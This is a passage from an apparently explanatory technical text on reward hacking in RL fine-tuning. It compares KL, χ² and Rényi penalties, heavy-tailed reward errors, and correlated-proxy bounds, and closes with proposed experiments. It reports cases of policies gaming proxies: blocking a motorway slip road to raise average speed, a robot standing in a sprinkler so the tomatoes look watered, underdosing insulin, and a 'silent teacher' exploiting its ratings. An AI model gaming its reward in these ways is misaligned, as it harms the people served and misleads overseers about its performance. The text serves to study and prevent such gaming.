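The protection a penalty can give also depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution has a light tail if the probability of exceeding x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

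Suppose first that V and X are independent and normally distributed, so both have light tails. The penalised optimum then raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. Weakening the penalty increases the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds for light-tailed errors in general, provided that the errors are independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper limit.

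Heavy tails allow a policy to gain proxy reward with almost no divergence. To construct such a policy, suppose the clone's average proxy reward is zero and choose a high score t. Raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, and lower the probability of everything else in proportion. A fraction c/t of the responses now score more than t, so the average is at least about c. The KL divergence is approximately

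(c/t) log[(c/t) / P(U > t)],

where P(U > t) is the clone's own probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence falls to zero as t grows.

The difference is large even in a simple example with c = 10:

| Clone's probability of scoring above t | t | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats |
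| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 nats |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 nats |

If c also grows slowly with t, the proxy reward increases without limit while the divergence still shrinks to zero. If the true reward has a light tail, it hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the clone almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy in the construction is about as useful as the clone.

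With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalised objective has no best policy at any penalty weight, because the normalising constant Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite. This doesn't determine which policy training will find. Kwa and colleagues think both the proxy reward and the divergence from the clone would probably grow in practice, which leaves open whether the true reward would improve.

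They then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to a normal distribution, as were the smaller model's scores on random text. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would score highly, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

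These tests suggest light tails, but they measured the total reward rather than the error, and no search can cover all possible text. A bounded reward cannot have heavy tails, but a policy can still game it. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher, for example, exploited a rating between 0 and 1 for each reply.

If errors are light-tailed, we still need to explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors depend on the true reward. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on middling responses, those within one standard deviation of the average. Let these errors be normal too, with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Middling responses then score above 6 more than a million times as often as excellent ones do. A policy optimised for the highest scores will produce middling responses,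 even though the reward model's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

### Penalising rare actions more heavily

The construction works because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1.

In the heavy-tailed example, it rises from about 100,000 when t is 1,000 to about 100 million when t is a million, while the KL divergence falls.

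Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting a related measure, the Rényi divergence, keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. One version of this divergence equals log(1 + χ²). In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, Rényi penalties also kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a χ² penalty for methods like DPO.

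A finite gain in proxy reward can still be worthless, so designers would prefer a guarantee about the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) provide one in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r across the situations and actions that the base policy visits, though it may break down elsewhere. They then use χ² divergence to compare how often the trained and base policies reach each situation and take each action there, giving later steps less weight.

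Let G be a policy's gain in reward over the base policy, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The bound is

G(true) ≥ [G(proxy) − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

This holds because, when both rewards are measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that has variance 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from the true reward.

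If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. At a proxy gain of 0.5 the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any true gain. The formula suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

This objective does well in the earlier example of asking under a faulty scorer, where no KL penalty raised the true reward above about −0.53. The correlation there is about 0.999, which gives a λ of 0.07. The best policy then asks 97 per cent of the time, games the reward 3 per cent of the time and earns about 0.80. But if λ is half as large, the best policy games the reward every time. This penalty, like the KL penalty, favours asking only because the clone already asks fairly often.

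### Penalising where a policy goes

Measuring visits instead of actions matters in long tasks. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a policy controls insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the proxy reward is higher when less is spent on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in each action, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties that measure only actions can guarantee a lower bound like theirs in general.

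The experiments covered five tasks: controlling insulin, directing self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a pandemic, writing chat responses and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. The traffic proxy was average speed, which the unpenalised policy raised by blocking the slip road so that cars already on the motorway could move freely. In the grid world, the robot could make all the tomatoes look watered by standing in a sprinkler.

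The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each method at its best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
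| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented almost all the damage in every task. This doesn't conflict with the 2022 result, because here the penalty is compared with unpenalised training that ran to the end, not with a run that stopped early. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, however, penalties on actions did little except return the policy to where it started.

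Switching the penalty from actions to visits helped most in the insulin task, while switching from KL to χ² usually made a smaller difference. When the penalty covered only the situations visited, KL did better than χ² in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The chat task has no separate figures for visits because each episode is a single response, which makes the action and visit penalties the same. They would differ for an assistant that holds long conversations or uses tools.

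The guarantee is hard to use because designers need to know r, which depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a developer could not do. The correlation can also be high despite a dangerous fault if the base policy rarely triggers it, as the gamed answer in the asking example shows. Cohen and colleagues' objection that a clone is not the human also still applies, because the penalty measures distance from the clone.

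In April 2026, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extended the method. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This gives the bound

G(true) ≥ r·G(proxy) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G(proxy)²).

The extension raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.375 to about 0.46 when r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9. However, a little algebra shows that the two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases. The extension therefore guarantees a larger improvement for policies that the earlier method already guaranteed would improve, but it doesn't guarantee improvement for any others.

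In tests on the same five tasks, the new method had the best worst-case reward and stayed competitive on true reward. It maximises worst-case reward, so the first result is less surprising. Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method estimates χ² with a second network, which distinguishes the two policies' visits, and that this network had received too little training. As a result, the policy still reached places that the base policy never visited. Training the network for longer improved the earlier method. They still had to choose r by trying several values, and settled on values from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the task.

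### Caution before reinforcement learning begins

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping the policy closer to its original behaviour during offline training, before reinforcement learning starts, makes later gaming worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model by DPO at three penalty weights, then trained each version online against learned reward models. Their measure of total gaming rose with the penalty weight, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

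This is weak evidence, because three unrelated numbers would come out in rising order one time in six. The proposed explanation is that a stronger offline penalty makes the model's responses less varied, but the proof sketch implies the opposite, and the measured variety was nearly the same in all three versions. The online penalty also got stronger as the offline weight rose, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

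### Telling a better policy from an earlier stop

Researchers would need to compare whole training runs to settle whether the penalty does more than stop training early. They could train the same clone with no penalty, with a KL penalty and with a χ² penalty on visits, trying each penalty at several strengths and saving the policy at regular intervals. If the best saved policy from each run earned the same true reward, the penalties would only be limiting how far training goes. If the best policies from the penalised runs earned more, the penalties would also be steering the policy toward better behaviour.

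The true reward should come from facts that the policy can't influence, since the policy can exploit a gold model's errors. The parcel company could train on customers' ratings and use its depot records only for evaluation. It could measure the errors in the ratings directly, and check whether they have heavy tails or grow as the policy moves away from the clone.

A second comparison should reflect what developers can know in practice. The researchers would choose the stopping point and penalty strength on one set of tasks, then use them unchanged on another set where they couldn't see the true reward. The penalty could be useful here even if its best result were no better than early stopping's, as long as its settings carried over more reliably to the new tasks.

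None of the gaming experiments above measured calibration, so the researchers should also count how often each policy outputs "let me check" when it doesn't have the answer. They could repeat the runs with a clone of clerks who had no screen, to see whether a penalty for departing from that more cautious policy discourages guesses that customers reward.
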